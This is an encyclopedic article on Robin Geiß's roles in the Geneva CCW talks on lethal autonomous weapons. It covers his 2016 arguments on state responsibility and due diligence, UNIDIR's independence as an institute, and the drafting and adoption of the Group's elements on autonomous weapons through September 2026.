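# Robin Geiß and the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons

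## The Geneva talks and Geiß's two roles in them

Robin Geiß (also spelled Geiss) is a German international lawyer who has had two roles in the talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) that states have held in Geneva since 2014. In April 2016 he spoke at them as a law professor from Glasgow, at the organisers' invitation. Since April 2021 he has directed the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), a Geneva research body that supplies the same states with research and brings their diplomats together.

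A lethal autonomous weapon system can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A drone whose pilot chooses the target remotely is therefore not one, though the two may look identical. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (2016), an essay by a participant in the early talks, gives the example of the American Reaper drone, whose piloted and autonomous versions would differ in their software but hardly at all in their casing. How many weapons the term covers depends on how strictly it is defined. In 2016 France reserved it for mobile machines with no link whatever to the chain of command, a definition that no existing weapon met. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), a coalition that wants a ban, listed the United States, Russia, Israel and the United Kingdom among the many states that agreed such weapons did not exist yet. Pakistan objected when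 the chair tried to record this as a common understanding.

International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight, whoever started it. An attacker must distinguish combatants from civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Applying either rule requires judgement about the particular situation, and much of the Geneva discussion is about how far a commander may leave that judgement to a machine.

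### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose full title refers to weapons that may be deemed "excessively injurious or to have indiscriminate effects". The convention itself contains only general provisions. Its restrictions on weapons are in separate protocols, each of which binds only the states that accept it. The five protocols so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. A state that joins the convention must accept at least two. States added the laser protocol in 1995 and the one on explosive remnants in 2003, and a treaty on LAWS could take the form of a sixth. States usually launch new protocols at the Review Conference, which normally meets every five years. According to the United Nations'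 transcript of preparations for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, one of the conference's two main committees deals with proposals for new protocols and with LAWS.

The forum's main attraction is its membership. The CCW had 123 parties in April 2016, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, and has 128 now. The states most likely to build autonomous weapons therefore take part in the talks, but under the consensus rule each can block a decision the others support.

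Under consensus, the chair proposes a text, and the meeting adopts it without a vote if no state formally objects. A government that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent. One government can also block a text that all the others want, even though it would remain free to stay out of the resulting protocol.

The talks sometimes end in deadlock. *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an overview by the digital policy observatory Digital Watch, describes how one round ended in April 2021 without a substantive report, and how delegations later that year could not agree on how to reflect their own deliberations. States can also stop the discussion before it reaches the substance. The *CCW Report* (2025) by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the meetings, reports that some states had refused to confirm the rules of procedure at past CCW meetings.

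More often the rule affects the wording. In April 2016 many advocates of a ban wanted to require "meaningful human control" over weapons. The United States preferred to speak of appropriate levels of human judgment, and France thought "meaningful human control" was self-contradictory, because a weapon under such control would not be autonomous. The German chair got round the dispute with "appropriate human involvement". *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* points out that this phrase had the advantage of being new. The text that states adopted called views on such involvement critically important and left them for further consideration. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, also asked to change the first draft's description of the CCW from "the appropriate forum" for LAWS to "an appropriate forum", to keep other venues open.

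A delegation that waits until the end has more leverage, because by then the others have the most to lose. In September 2026 Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute to a text three years in the making, and that important paragraphs had been lost. Austria still accepted the outcome. Supporters of the rule can reply that Russia, China and the United Kingdom also welcomed it, and might not have welcomed a stronger one. But welcoming an outcome does not commit a state to much. At the same meeting, Russia repeated that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

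### From informal meetings to a formal group

In 2013 the CCW's member states instructed their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on LAWS. France proposed the meeting and chaired it in May 2014. Germany chaired the next two, in April 2015 and April 2016. Attendance grew from 87 states and 18 outside experts in 2014 to 95 states and 34 outside experts in 2016. The meetings were for discussion, and the chair reported on them in a personal capacity.

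The 2016 meeting, held from 11 to 15 April, had a slightly broader mandate. Participants could agree by consensus on recommendations to the Fifth Review Conference that December, according to the mandate reproduced on the meeting page of UNODA, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. They agreed on recommendations and proposed a standing body. The Review Conference then established the Group of Governmental Experts (the Group), which held its first session from 13 to 17 November 2017.

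Every CCW state may take part in the Group, and states outside the treaty, international organisations and campaign groups may attend. Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting* reports that the Group concluded at the end of its first session that IHL applies fully to LAWS and that states remain responsible for deploying any new weapon. The Group has met every year since. From 2024 it worked on a draft known as the rolling text, and in September 2026 it adopted a final report by consensus for the Seventh Review Conference to consider that November.

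### An expert with opinions of his own

Geiß came to the subject from humanitarian law. He has a doctorate from Kiel and a master's degree from New York University. The United Nations' *Robin Geiss* (2021), a biography from the time of his appointment, says he was a legal adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) from 2004 to 2005 and again from 2007 to 2010. The ICRC is a Geneva organisation that works to protect victims of war and to promote humanitarian law. He then held a chair of public international and European law at Potsdam from 2011 to 2013 and directed a research project at the Freie Universität Berlin from 2014 to 2017.

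The two posts closest to the Geneva talks are harder to date. UNIDIR's *Robin Geiss*, his current official biography, describes him as a former tenured professor at the University of Glasgow, where he directed the Glasgow Centre for International Law and Security. It also lists him as a former Swiss Chair of International Humanitarian Law at the Geneva Academy, a centre for IHL and human rights. Neither biography gives years for either post. He was at Glasgow by April 2016, when he signed his paper for the experts' meeting as the university's Professor of International Law and Security. In February 2021, the UN still described both posts as his most recent.

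Geiß wrote a 2015 report on the international law dimension of autonomous weapons for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation in Berlin, according to the bibliography in MDWiki's *Robin Geiss*. The organisers of the April 2016 meeting put him in the session on challenges to IHL, where his subject was accountability, according to the University of Glasgow School of Law's *UN Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in Geneva* (2016), a news item signed by Geiß himself.

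As an outside expert at the meeting, Geiß spoke only for himself. The paper he submitted, *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2016), opens with an offer to contribute "my views" and repeats "in my view" where he takes sides. He argued that states can be held legally responsible for what these weapons do and recommended clearer duties to limit the risk. A German ambassador, Michael Biontino, chaired the meeting, but Geiß's views were not a German position, and no delegation had to respond to them. On 18 April, at an event at NATO headquarters in Brussels, Geiß went further, saying that a human being must keep control of every life-or-death decision, according to the University of Glasgow School of Law.

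### The director of a UN institute

UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced Geiß's appointment to UNIDIR on 5 February 2021. Geiß succeeded Renata Dwan of Ireland and took up the post in April, the same month the Group closed its stalled round of talks.

France proposed UNIDIR in 1978, and the institute began work in October 1980. The General Assembly approved its statute in December 1984 by 141 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research*, 1984). The statute, reproduced in full in a UNIDIR brochure (1996), makes the institute an "autonomous institution within the framework of the United Nations" that conducts independent research. This research should help all states take part in disarmament efforts with adequate information, and should assist negotiations through "objective and factual studies". The Secretary-General appoints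 the director after consulting a board of trustees, which also adopts the work programme.

UNIDIR is not a party to the CCW, so it can neither join nor break a consensus at the talks. It does not run the meetings either, since UNODA provides the secretariat. During the Group's March 2025 session, UNIDIR held a lunchtime event on how IHL applies to LAWS. Its notice for the event, *The application of international humanitarian law in relation to lethal autonomous weapons* (2025), describes a background paper on the existing views of states and scholars, and consultations in four regions of the world. Representatives of the Netherlands, Brazil, South Africa and Singapore were to share their reflections. UNODA lists a second event, in September 2025, on the use of LAWS in air, land and naval warfare. In an interview with Genève internationale early in his time as director (*The Interview*), Geiß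 called the institute "a discreet venue for dialogue amongst policymakers" on sensitive subjects.

Under Article IV of the statute, the director and staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or any authority outside the UN, which protects Geiß from pressure. They must also refrain from "any action which might reflect on their position as international officials", which is a vague limit on his conduct. This does not ban opinions about weapons law, and the statute includes "stimulating new initiatives for new negotiations" among the purposes of the institute's research. A director who thought states should negotiate a LAWS protocol could probably say so without breaching the statute.

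Money and access probably matter more. UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2025) states that the institute has 71 staff and relies on voluntary funding for 95 per cent of its budget. All five permanent members of the Security Council contribute, as do 41 other donors, and the report attributes the institute's usefulness to "the trust of actors on every side". The donors disagree about LAWS, and they include Russia, which opposes new restrictions. A director who publicly backed one camp would risk losing both funding and the other camp's attendance at the institute's closed meetings. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Activities and operations of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2024) shows that member states know of the financial weakness, since it urges donors to attach few conditions to their money to protect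 UNIDIR's "viability, independence, impartiality" and the quality of its work.

The same director's report does warn, in general terms, that artificial intelligence and other technologies "are racing ahead of regulation and could spiral out of control". But the board of trustees endorsed that report and it sets out the institute's position, so it is poor evidence of what Geiß personally thinks about a LAWS treaty. Geiß's 2016 recommendations are likewise poor evidence of UNIDIR's policy. Secretary-General Guterres has called on states to conclude negotiations on autonomous weapons, but UNIDIR is autonomous, so the call is his own and cannot be attributed to Geiß.

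### His documented appearances

Only one documented appearance by Geiß belongs to the LAWS talks themselves. The others below come from different settings.

- **11–15 April 2016:** the third CCW Meeting of Experts in Geneva, where he spoke as a Glasgow professor and submitted a written paper.
- **18 April 2016:** an event on autonomous weapons at NATO headquarters, also as a professor.
- **22 November 2021:** the Security Council, where Geiß (2021) spoke as UNIDIR's director in a debate on small arms.
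- **27 June 2023:** UNIDIR's own Innovations Dialogue in Geneva, which he opened, as a photograph on the page About UNIDIR shows.
- **26 October 2023:** the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, where Geiß (2023) again spoke as director.

No statement by Geiß to the 2014 and 2015 expert meetings has been found, nor any to a session of the Group since he became director. This does not prove he was absent. Most entries in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), for example, give only a delegation's name and "Mr." or "Ms.", which would not identify him even if he had spoken. The notices for UNIDIR's two events in 2025 do not name him either.

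## What Geiß told states in 2016 about risk and responsibility

Geiß addressed the experts' meeting on 13 April 2016. The chair, Michael Biontino, had asked him to analyse risk and accountability, according to *Shaping the global regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an account of Geiß's influence that the University of Glasgow submitted to a national research assessment. Germany's foreign ministry reprinted his paper in a 2017 collection that Geiß edited, and sent it to all 124 states then party to the CCW.

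Under international law, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. In his three-page paper, Geiß argues that autonomy causes little difficulty in attributing conduct to a state but can cause considerable difficulty in establishing a breach.

### Less control, weaker accountability

Geiß starts from the usual legal basis for blame, which is that somebody controlled what happened or could have foreseen it. The users of a more autonomous weapon have less control over what it does and are less able to foresee it, so it is harder to hold anyone accountable on that basis. He notes that self-driving cars raise the same difficulty.

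At the meeting, Norway spoke of an "accountability gap", in which a weapon might break the law and nobody would answer for it. Geiß denies that such a gap is inevitable. He thinks states can close it by regulating and by clarifying existing law, at least for state responsibility, but he concedes that individual criminal responsibility raises greater conceptual difficulties. He also rejects proposals to make robots legal persons, or "e-persons", as unnecessary, because nothing in principle prevents a court from holding the state or the human behind the robot accountable. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) disagrees with Geiß on most other points but reaches the same conclusion about robots, arguing that punishment cannot deter a machine and that a machine cannot perceive that it is being punished.

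### Neither a ban nor a weapons review alone

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Geiß calls this the logical starting point, because nobody may field a weapon that cannot comply with the law. But any weapon may still malfunction in combat after passing a thorough review. The concern with autonomous weapons is that this risk stays unusually high even after testing. Geiß calls this "predictable unpredictability", meaning that users know the system may behave unexpectedly but don't know what it will do.

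He says some people want to ban autonomous weapons because of this remaining risk, while others consider the risk generally acceptable once the review is complete. He thinks both positions go too far.

His point about the reviews is well supported. In a briefing paper for the same meeting, Article 36, a British campaign group named after the provision, pointed out that no international body oversees the reviews and that no agreed standards exist for them. States need not publish the results, and fewer than thirty were known to have a review process at all. At the meeting, India asked the states that conduct reviews how often they had rejected a weapon (Wareham, *Report on Activities*, 2016). The ICRC considers the reviews critical, but it noted in its *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016) that no standard methods existed for testing how reliable or predictable an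 autonomous weapon is. So if a review settles the matter, the state that wants the weapon decides in private how much risk to other people is acceptable.

Geiß says much less about why he thinks a ban goes too far. Readers have to infer his reasons from the rest of the paper, where he argues that precautions can reduce the risk and that the risk depends heavily on where a state uses the weapon. A supporter of a ban could accept both points and still doubt that armies would take the precautions.

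### From the weapon's act to the state's breach

Attribution is the easy step, because a soldier is an organ of the state. If a member of State A's armed forces decides to send a robot on a combat mission, everything the robot does on that mission is attributable to State A, however autonomous the robot is. Geiß limits the claim to cases in which humans decide on deployment and does not discuss weapons that another machine launches. The ICRC took the same view of state responsibility, adding that a state would also be responsible for using a system it had not adequately tested or reviewed.

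The harder step is to show that the conduct broke a rule. Some rules of humanitarian law are breached whenever certain objective facts exist, whatever anyone intended. Others require fault, which means intent, recklessness or negligence. Geiß does not regard it as settled which rules belong in which group, and he gives no examples. A flat ban on using a certain type of weapon plausibly belongs in the first group. It seems less clear that the rule against excessive civilian harm does, because it concerns the harm an attacker expected, and a state could argue that nobody expected what the machine did.

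Geiß illustrates the problem with a scenario in which a commander fields a thoroughly tested and properly authorised autonomous weapon on a complex, changing battlefield, and the weapon unexpectedly violates the laws of armed conflict. Nothing indicates that the commander acted with intent or negligence. Geiß does not specify the violation, but the weapon might, for example, fire on a group of civilians.

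If the rule against firing on civilians is objective, State A is responsible because the weapon fired on civilians and its act counts as the state's own. The commander's good faith does not matter. If the rule requires fault, State A has committed no wrongful act, even though the attribution and the casualties are the same. The commander was careful, and a robot cannot be at fault because intent and negligence are human mental states.

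Geiß also warns that even if somebody was careless, the complexity of the system may make it difficult to prove what went wrong. In *War Torts*, an American law review article published a month after the meeting, Crootof (2016) cautions against assuming that investigators could settle responsibility by reading the code, because teams write programs with millions of lines and no member of the team knows the whole program.

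How much of a gap this leaves depends on whether the main rules protecting civilians require fault, which Geiß does not say. If they don't, states are already responsible for most accidents with autonomous weapons, and the remaining difficulty is evidence. If many of them do, a state could use a weapon it knows to be unpredictable and escape responsibility because it had not predicted the result.

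### Liability without fault

The first of Geiß's two remedies is a new liability regime, based on either strict or presumed liability. Under strict liability, nobody would have to prove fault. Under presumed liability, the state would have to prove it was not at fault. Geiß does not compare the two, but they could lead to different outcomes in his scenario. State A would be liable under strict liability, but under presumed liability it might well win by producing its test records and the commander's orders. Presumed liability helps victims who cannot prove carelessness, but not if there was no carelessness.

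He reasons that a state that benefits strategically from a poorly understood technology should also be held responsible when its inherent risks materialise. He cites the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Space Liability Convention of 1972 as precedents for high-risk activities. Under the 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space must pay for the damage it causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless. He also mentions the carmaker Volvo's pledge to be "fully liable" for accidents caused by its self-driving technology.

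Geiß himself raises the main difficulty, that weapons are supposed to cause damage. Something has gone wrong when a satellite falls on a house, but a missile strike on a building may be lawful even if it kills civilians. Strict liability for all damage would make states pay for lawful attacks too. He says that applying such a regime in armed conflict requires further reflection, but does not elaborate.

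One way round this is Crootof's proposal to hold states responsible for "war torts", which she defines as serious violations of humanitarian law. She too makes a case for strict liability, but under her proposal states would not be liable for lawful attacks. If the rule in question itself requires fault, though, a treaty would still have to settle whether an accident without fault counts as a violation, which Geiß left open.

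Crootof observes that states apparently have little interest in creating effective international regimes for civil wrongs. Her evidence comes from environmental law, where governments negotiated more than a dozen civil liability treaties and few entered into force. The space treaties therefore look more like an exception than a model. The Volvo comparison is weaker still, because a carmaker faces customers and class-action lawyers. "You don't really have liability in war," the roboticist and philosopher Peter Asaro told the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with risks from technology.

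This means that states have to rely mainly on Geiß's other remedy, which requires no new liability treaty. It does not refute his argument, since he did not claim that states were ready to accept strict liability.

### Precautions before deployment

Geiß recommends that states put more emphasis on what they must do before they use the weapon. If international law required particular precautions, a state's failure to take them would itself be a wrongful act, and nobody would need to establish what happened inside the machine.

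Geiß finds a legal basis in common Article 1, the opening article of all four Geneva Conventions, which requires states to ensure respect for the conventions in all circumstances. He reads this as a due diligence obligation, a duty to do what a reasonable actor would do under the circumstances. But nobody yet knows what is reasonable with a new technology when there are no benchmarks or practical experience to go by. Geiß says the obligations remain "empty shells" until states spell this out.

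He names several precautions:

- devices that deactivate the weapon automatically
- monitoring in real time
- conservative programming, for which his shorthand is "shoot second" and "double-check"

Geiß told states that obligations become stricter as the risk increases. They would be rather light for a robot in a predetermined area with no people present, and very strict for one in a complex, fast-changing urban area. The weapon's features and the range of its tasks also matter.

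The ICRC drew a similar contrast at the same meeting. It said a stationary missile-defence system with a single task in an uncluttered environment might be predictable enough, but a mobile system with several tasks in a cluttered environment might not be. It added that the risks might be too high to allow the use of a weapon at all, or that reducing them might require removing the weapon's autonomy. Geiß does not say whether his scale has a point at which risk is too high to allow use. If it does, a strict duty of precaution could amount to a ban on use in cities.

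Human Rights Watch had already argued against the idea that dangerous weapons are acceptable if used only in safe places. Before the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, their defenders often argued that an army could lawfully fire them at a military target in an otherwise unpopulated desert. Even generally responsible armies then used them widely in populated areas. This is good evidence that restrictions on where a weapon may be used tend to fail. The parallel with Geiß's proposal is not exact, because engineers can build a deactivation device into a robot, while nothing in a cluster bomb stops a crew from dropping it on a town. Human Rights Watch replies that repressive governments and armed groups could alter or override the robot's programming.

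Due diligence has another limit. If State A in the scenario took every precaution the law required and the weapon still fired on civilians, it would not have been negligent. Only strict liability would cover that case, which helps explain why Geiß wanted the two remedies to complement each other.

The University of Glasgow quotes a letter from a senior ICRC lawyer who credits Geiß with helping to turn the debate towards due diligence. The university collected the letter to demonstrate his influence, so it is likely to be favourable, but the lawyer was well placed to judge. States' duties were defined more slowly. In 2022 Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, were still working out which acts and omissions would put a state in breach. Geiß and Lahmann (2024), in *Introduction to Research Handbook on Warfare and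 Artificial Intelligence*, ask which due diligence obligations customary law imposes on states that use military AI, eight years after Geiß called for an answer. He was directing UNIDIR by then, but the book carries a notice that its views are not necessarily the institute's. States adopted general principles on accountability and risk mitigation in 2019 and agreed further provisions on both in September 2026.

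### Commanders and victims

Geiß's concession about criminal responsibility covers much of what worries his opponents. For Human Rights Watch, accountability means above all that somebody can stand trial, because punishment deters future crimes and gives victims some satisfaction. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon without criminal intent would usually escape direct liability. Command responsibility holds superiors liable if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. It does not fit either, because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a robot cannot form the necessary intent. Even if a court ignored that problem, the commander might have had no reason to expect the unlawful act, or no time to stop it.

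The ICRC was less pessimistic. It thought a commander who knowingly deployed a weapon whose effects nobody could predict might be criminally responsible for serious violations, if the decision was reckless in the circumstances. This makes the gap much narrower, because it is harder to call a commander careful for using a weapon known to be unpredictable. It does not cover Geiß's scenario, in which the commander relied on thorough testing, but criminal law does not normally punish careful people for accidents with ordinary weapons either. The objection is strongest if such accidents become frequent, as Human Rights Watch fears.

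State responsibility cannot fully replace a trial, because it can establish that a state broke the law and owes reparation but cannot send anyone to prison. According to Wareham's summary, Cecilie Hellestveit, who spoke on the same panel as Geiß, said that humanitarian law is enforced primarily through command responsibility and a chain of accountability. If she is right, Geiß's solution is strongest on state responsibility, which plays a smaller role in enforcement.

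It also leaves open who would bring the claim. Crootof (2022), in a later article also titled *War Torts*, states that international law gives civilians no individual remedy for the destruction of their property, bodies or lives in war, whatever the weapon. Their own government may seek compensation from the state that attacked them, but it may have other priorities or may itself have deployed the weapon. The International Criminal Court can order reparations only against a convicted person, so it cannot order them when no individual is guilty. National courts offer little more. Human Rights Watch describes the immunity of the American military and its contractors as an almost insurmountable hurdle to civil suits.

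Geiß's paper proposes no court or claims procedure. That does not make his account of the law wrong, since a state can be responsible even if nobody can sue it. But without a forum, a family in his scenario would be unable to bring a claim, even though strict liability would strengthen their legal argument.

### Human control and a ban on other grounds

At the NATO event in Brussels, five days after his Geneva talk, Geiß gave legal and ethical reasons for keeping life-and-death decisions under human control. According to the University of Glasgow School of Law, he said that fully autonomous systems should not make targeting decisions that affect the right to life or physical integrity.

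The previous October, Geiß (2015) had used much the same language in *The International-Law Dimension of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, but also recommended that Germany seek a binding international ban on completely autonomous lethal weapons systems, at the CCW and elsewhere if necessary. Six months later, he told the CCW meeting that a ban went too far.

The two positions are compatible if Geiß was rejecting only a ban based on the risk of accidents when he spoke in Geneva. A ban on delegating life-and-death decisions would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. The two positions may also concern different weapons, since the Geneva paper deals with autonomous weapons in general, including robots in areas without people, while the 2015 recommendation concerned only completely autonomous lethal weapons.

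This is probably what he meant, but it is still hard to square with the 2015 study, which required a human being to take the final decision over life and death. If the weapon in his Geneva scenario selects human targets by itself, no human being took that decision, and the ban he had recommended would seem to cover it. Yet in Geneva he treated it as a weapon that a state may field and whose accidents need a liability regime. He may simply have been describing the law as it stood, under which deployment was "not (per se) unlawful". The Brussels wording is also looser, and a commander who chose the area and could switch the weapon off might satisfy it. The ICRC had asked states a week earlier whether it is enough for a person to program and deploy the weapon, or whether human judgement must bear on each attack. No statement has been found in which Geiß reconciles the two positions.

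His other writing from this period does not resolve the matter. *Present futures* (2016), the concluding chapter he wrote with Nehal Bhuta and Susanne Beck for a collection they co-edited, opens with the idea that arguments about future machines are also arguments about what is distinctively human. In a 2017 chapter subtitled *A Paradigm Shift for the Law of Armed Conflict?*, Geiß and Henning Lahmann ask whether rules designed for humans suit the conduct of autonomous weapons at all. This question is more sceptical than any in the Geneva paper, where Geiß assumes that the existing rules apply and mostly need clarifying.

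He seems to have still believed that some of these weapons should be illegal. According to the University of Glasgow, he briefed a Norwegian committee in 2019 on topics that included the criteria for autonomous weapons "that ought to be prohibited". The committee was revising the ethical guidelines of the state pension fund. The phrase is the university's, but he could hardly have advised on such criteria if he thought no autonomous weapon met them.

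## The rolling text, the agreed elements and the new mandate

Eight years after Geiß asked states to spell out the precautions they were required to take, the Group began drafting provisions that specified some of them. Its mandate left open whether the result would be legally binding.

### A mandate that left the legal form open

In November 2023 the CCW's member states gave the Group a mandate for 2024–2026 to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", along with other possible measures (reprinted in United Nations, 2025). An instrument could be a treaty, such as a sixth protocol, or a political declaration without legal force. An element is a provision that could go into either. The Group had to report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026, though states hoped it would finish a year earlier.

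Without this formula, opponents of a treaty would have had good reason to block the drafting at the start. The Group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept to it. In May 2025, he noted at a briefing for diplomats in New York that the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president wanted a legally binding instrument, and said that this went beyond his mandate (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). When he opened the last session in August 2026, he described the Group's task as "Nothing less, but also nothing more" (United Nations, 2026, transcript).

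Each side used the open wording to support its own position. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 such states, including 70 parties to the CCW, more than half its membership. A United Nations transcript shows that Türkiye, by contrast, said hours before the Group adopted its report that the elements created no new obligations, that every "must" in them only restated duties a state already had, and that the work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument.

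### How the draft developed

In den Bosch proposed the rolling text during the Group's second session in 2024. He compiled it from states' proposals at the first session and the Group's earlier work, and called it his "best guess" at what a set of elements could look like. It had five parts, which delegates called boxes: a characterisation of LAWS, the application of IHL, prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and responsibility.

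He planned to revise it at every formal session but ended up revising it more often. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a version from November 2024, new drafts of the first three boxes on 5 and 6 March 2025, a full update on 12 May, and two more drafts of the first box on 3 and 4 September. Further versions followed in December 2025 and June 2026, according to UNODA, before the chair moved the elements into a draft final report in July. The Group spent thirty days in formal session over the three years, and the chair held many informal consultations in between.

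The December version opened with a warning that nothing had reached consensus "until everything has reached consensus", so any delegation could reopen any paragraph until the last evening. At a consultation in January 2026, in den Bosch urged delegations to stop raising new ideas and objections and look for solutions (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). On the afternoon of 4 September, the last scheduled day of the talks, the report was still unfinished. He suspended the meeting and proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic convention by which a session that overruns still counts as the same day. The report is therefore dated 4 September, although according to Human Rights Watch, the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

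### What counts as a LAWS

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 characterised a LAWS by the tasks of identifying, selecting and engaging a target. A system still counted as a LAWS if an operator had set the target's parameters or if it was used only to damage objects. States could modify the characterisation later or exclude certain types of system.

The word "identify" was contentious. The chair had restored it in December, and Human Rights Watch feared that it would narrow the scope. If the text covers only weapons that identify, select and engage targets themselves, a state could argue that a weapon is not covered when a person identifies the targets, even if the machine then chooses which to strike and fires.

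The final wording covers any system that "is capable of" these tasks. In den Bosch explained on the last day that a system's design purpose and primary function did not matter, and that the Group had considered but not adopted proposals based on those criteria. A state therefore cannot exempt a drone by saying that it was built mainly for piloted flight.

The Group also added a sentence about a "specific group of targets", which the chair distinguished from a general category. Suppose a commander has found a particular column of tanks and sends a weapon that can attack only that column. By implication, the weapon is not a LAWS, because people have determined the targets. A weapon sent to destroy any tank it finds in a valley is a LAWS, because the weapon selects which objects to attack. On the chair's reading, a weapon that could do both would count as a LAWS regardless of its orders. Nigeria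 supported the word "specific" as a clarification, according to United Nations transcripts. No delegation challenged the chair's explanation when he read it out, but a statement from the chair carries less weight than wording in the text.

### Humanitarian law and human control

Under the December draft, IHL applied fully to the development and use of LAWS and imposed its duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines. The draft prohibited LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. It also prohibited using LAWS when nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as IHL requires.

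Human Rights Watch objected that these prohibitions largely repeated existing law. The criticism is fair because using a weapon that cannot comply with IHL is already unlawful. Before the final session, the ICRC (2026) argued for keeping the existing elements and adding two restrictions to any future treaty. One would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The other would limit all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as a tank, but not a house that soldiers are occupying.

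The clause that drew particular criticism let states keep or acquire a minimum number of LAWS that could not comply with IHL, for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair said he had taken it from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. According to Acheson, observers replied that the convention prohibits a defined set of weapons and requires reporting, while the draft would let states keep weapons that IHL already forbids, without requiring reporting.

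The longest provisions concerned "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that in den Bosch had proposed in May 2025. He thought everyone agreed that some human involvement was necessary, but not on how direct it had to be. He asked whether an operator taking a device out of its box before use counted as intervention, and answered "Probably not".

The December draft treated such judgement and control as necessary for compliance with the law and listed ways of ensuring it. States should:

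- have a human assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention
- make sure that the weapon can be deactivated in time, or that it destroys or disables itself
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

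Human Rights Watch wanted a further step, an explicit prohibition on systems that inherently lack this control.

By the last day, Türkiye was referring to "control and human judgment", and the chair used similar words when he presented the report, so the qualifier "context-appropriate" seems to have been dropped. Türkiye added that the phrase did not require constant direct control in every phase of use. Human Rights Watch also reports that the final version narrowed the scope from all international law to IHL and cut the reference to ethical considerations. The ethics cut is clear from the December draft, which had called for "due regard" for ethics in the chain of command. The narrowing to IHL is less certain, because In den Bosch described the control requirement as serving compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict, which can include human rights law. Panama had defended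 the draft on this ground in the final week, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch may have had other provisions in mind.

### Precautions and accountability

The fourth part of the December draft covered a system's whole life cycle. Under it, states should conduct a legal review of any new LAWS, repeat the review after any modification that significantly changes its targeting or effects, test the system in realistic simulations, and train the people who use it. They should also guard against bias in the data and against automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output too readily.

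All of this came under the heading that states "should" act "in addition to their legal obligations". Human Rights Watch wanted the qualifier deleted, since Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already obliges many states to review new weapons. The text on legal reviews apparently became stronger. In its statement on the last day, Türkiye listed that paragraph among those with a "must" and insisted that each state would conduct reviews only according to its own obligations. Türkiye is not a party to the Protocol, so it had a reason to care whether the text said "should" or "must".

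An earlier rolling text required the effects of LAWS to be adequately "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for their use. The chair removed that language before December, and Human Rights Watch asked him to restore it. A later draft brought some of it back. A United Nations transcript shows a delegation welcoming the introduction of predictability, explainability and traceability during the final week. According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted version has none of the four terms. In den Bosch says the agreed elements still require that the use and anticipated effects of LAWS "can be understood". A commander who must understand a weapon's likely effects needs some ability to predict them, so part of the idea survives. But investigators would have needed traceability to explain afterwards why a machine fired.

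References to design and development were also removed. This could matter a good deal, because engineers determine much of an autonomous weapon's behaviour before a soldier receives it. The chair's summary still mentions risk mitigation at various stages of the life cycle.

The December draft provided that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about LAWS, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". States would have to suppress violations and maintain internal mechanisms for investigating incidents. They should also provide understandable interfaces, instructions and training. The draft did not provide for compensation to victims. In the final week Peru called the provisions on machines and on the chain of command major achievements, according to a United Nations transcript.

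### The argument over the late changes

Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened widely supported provisions. Austria had complained of fundamental changes at the last minute but did not name any state. It still called the common understanding "no minor feat" and wanted states to use it as the basis for a protocol.

According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch defended the result when he presented it the following week during preparations for the Review Conference. He called it "monumental" and said it was no single delegation's preferred outcome. He acknowledged that each delegation had felt obliged to make difficult concessions, but denied that this was a loss. He had already said at the New York briefing that he preferred a slower agreement with everybody on board to a quick one with little support among militarily significant states.

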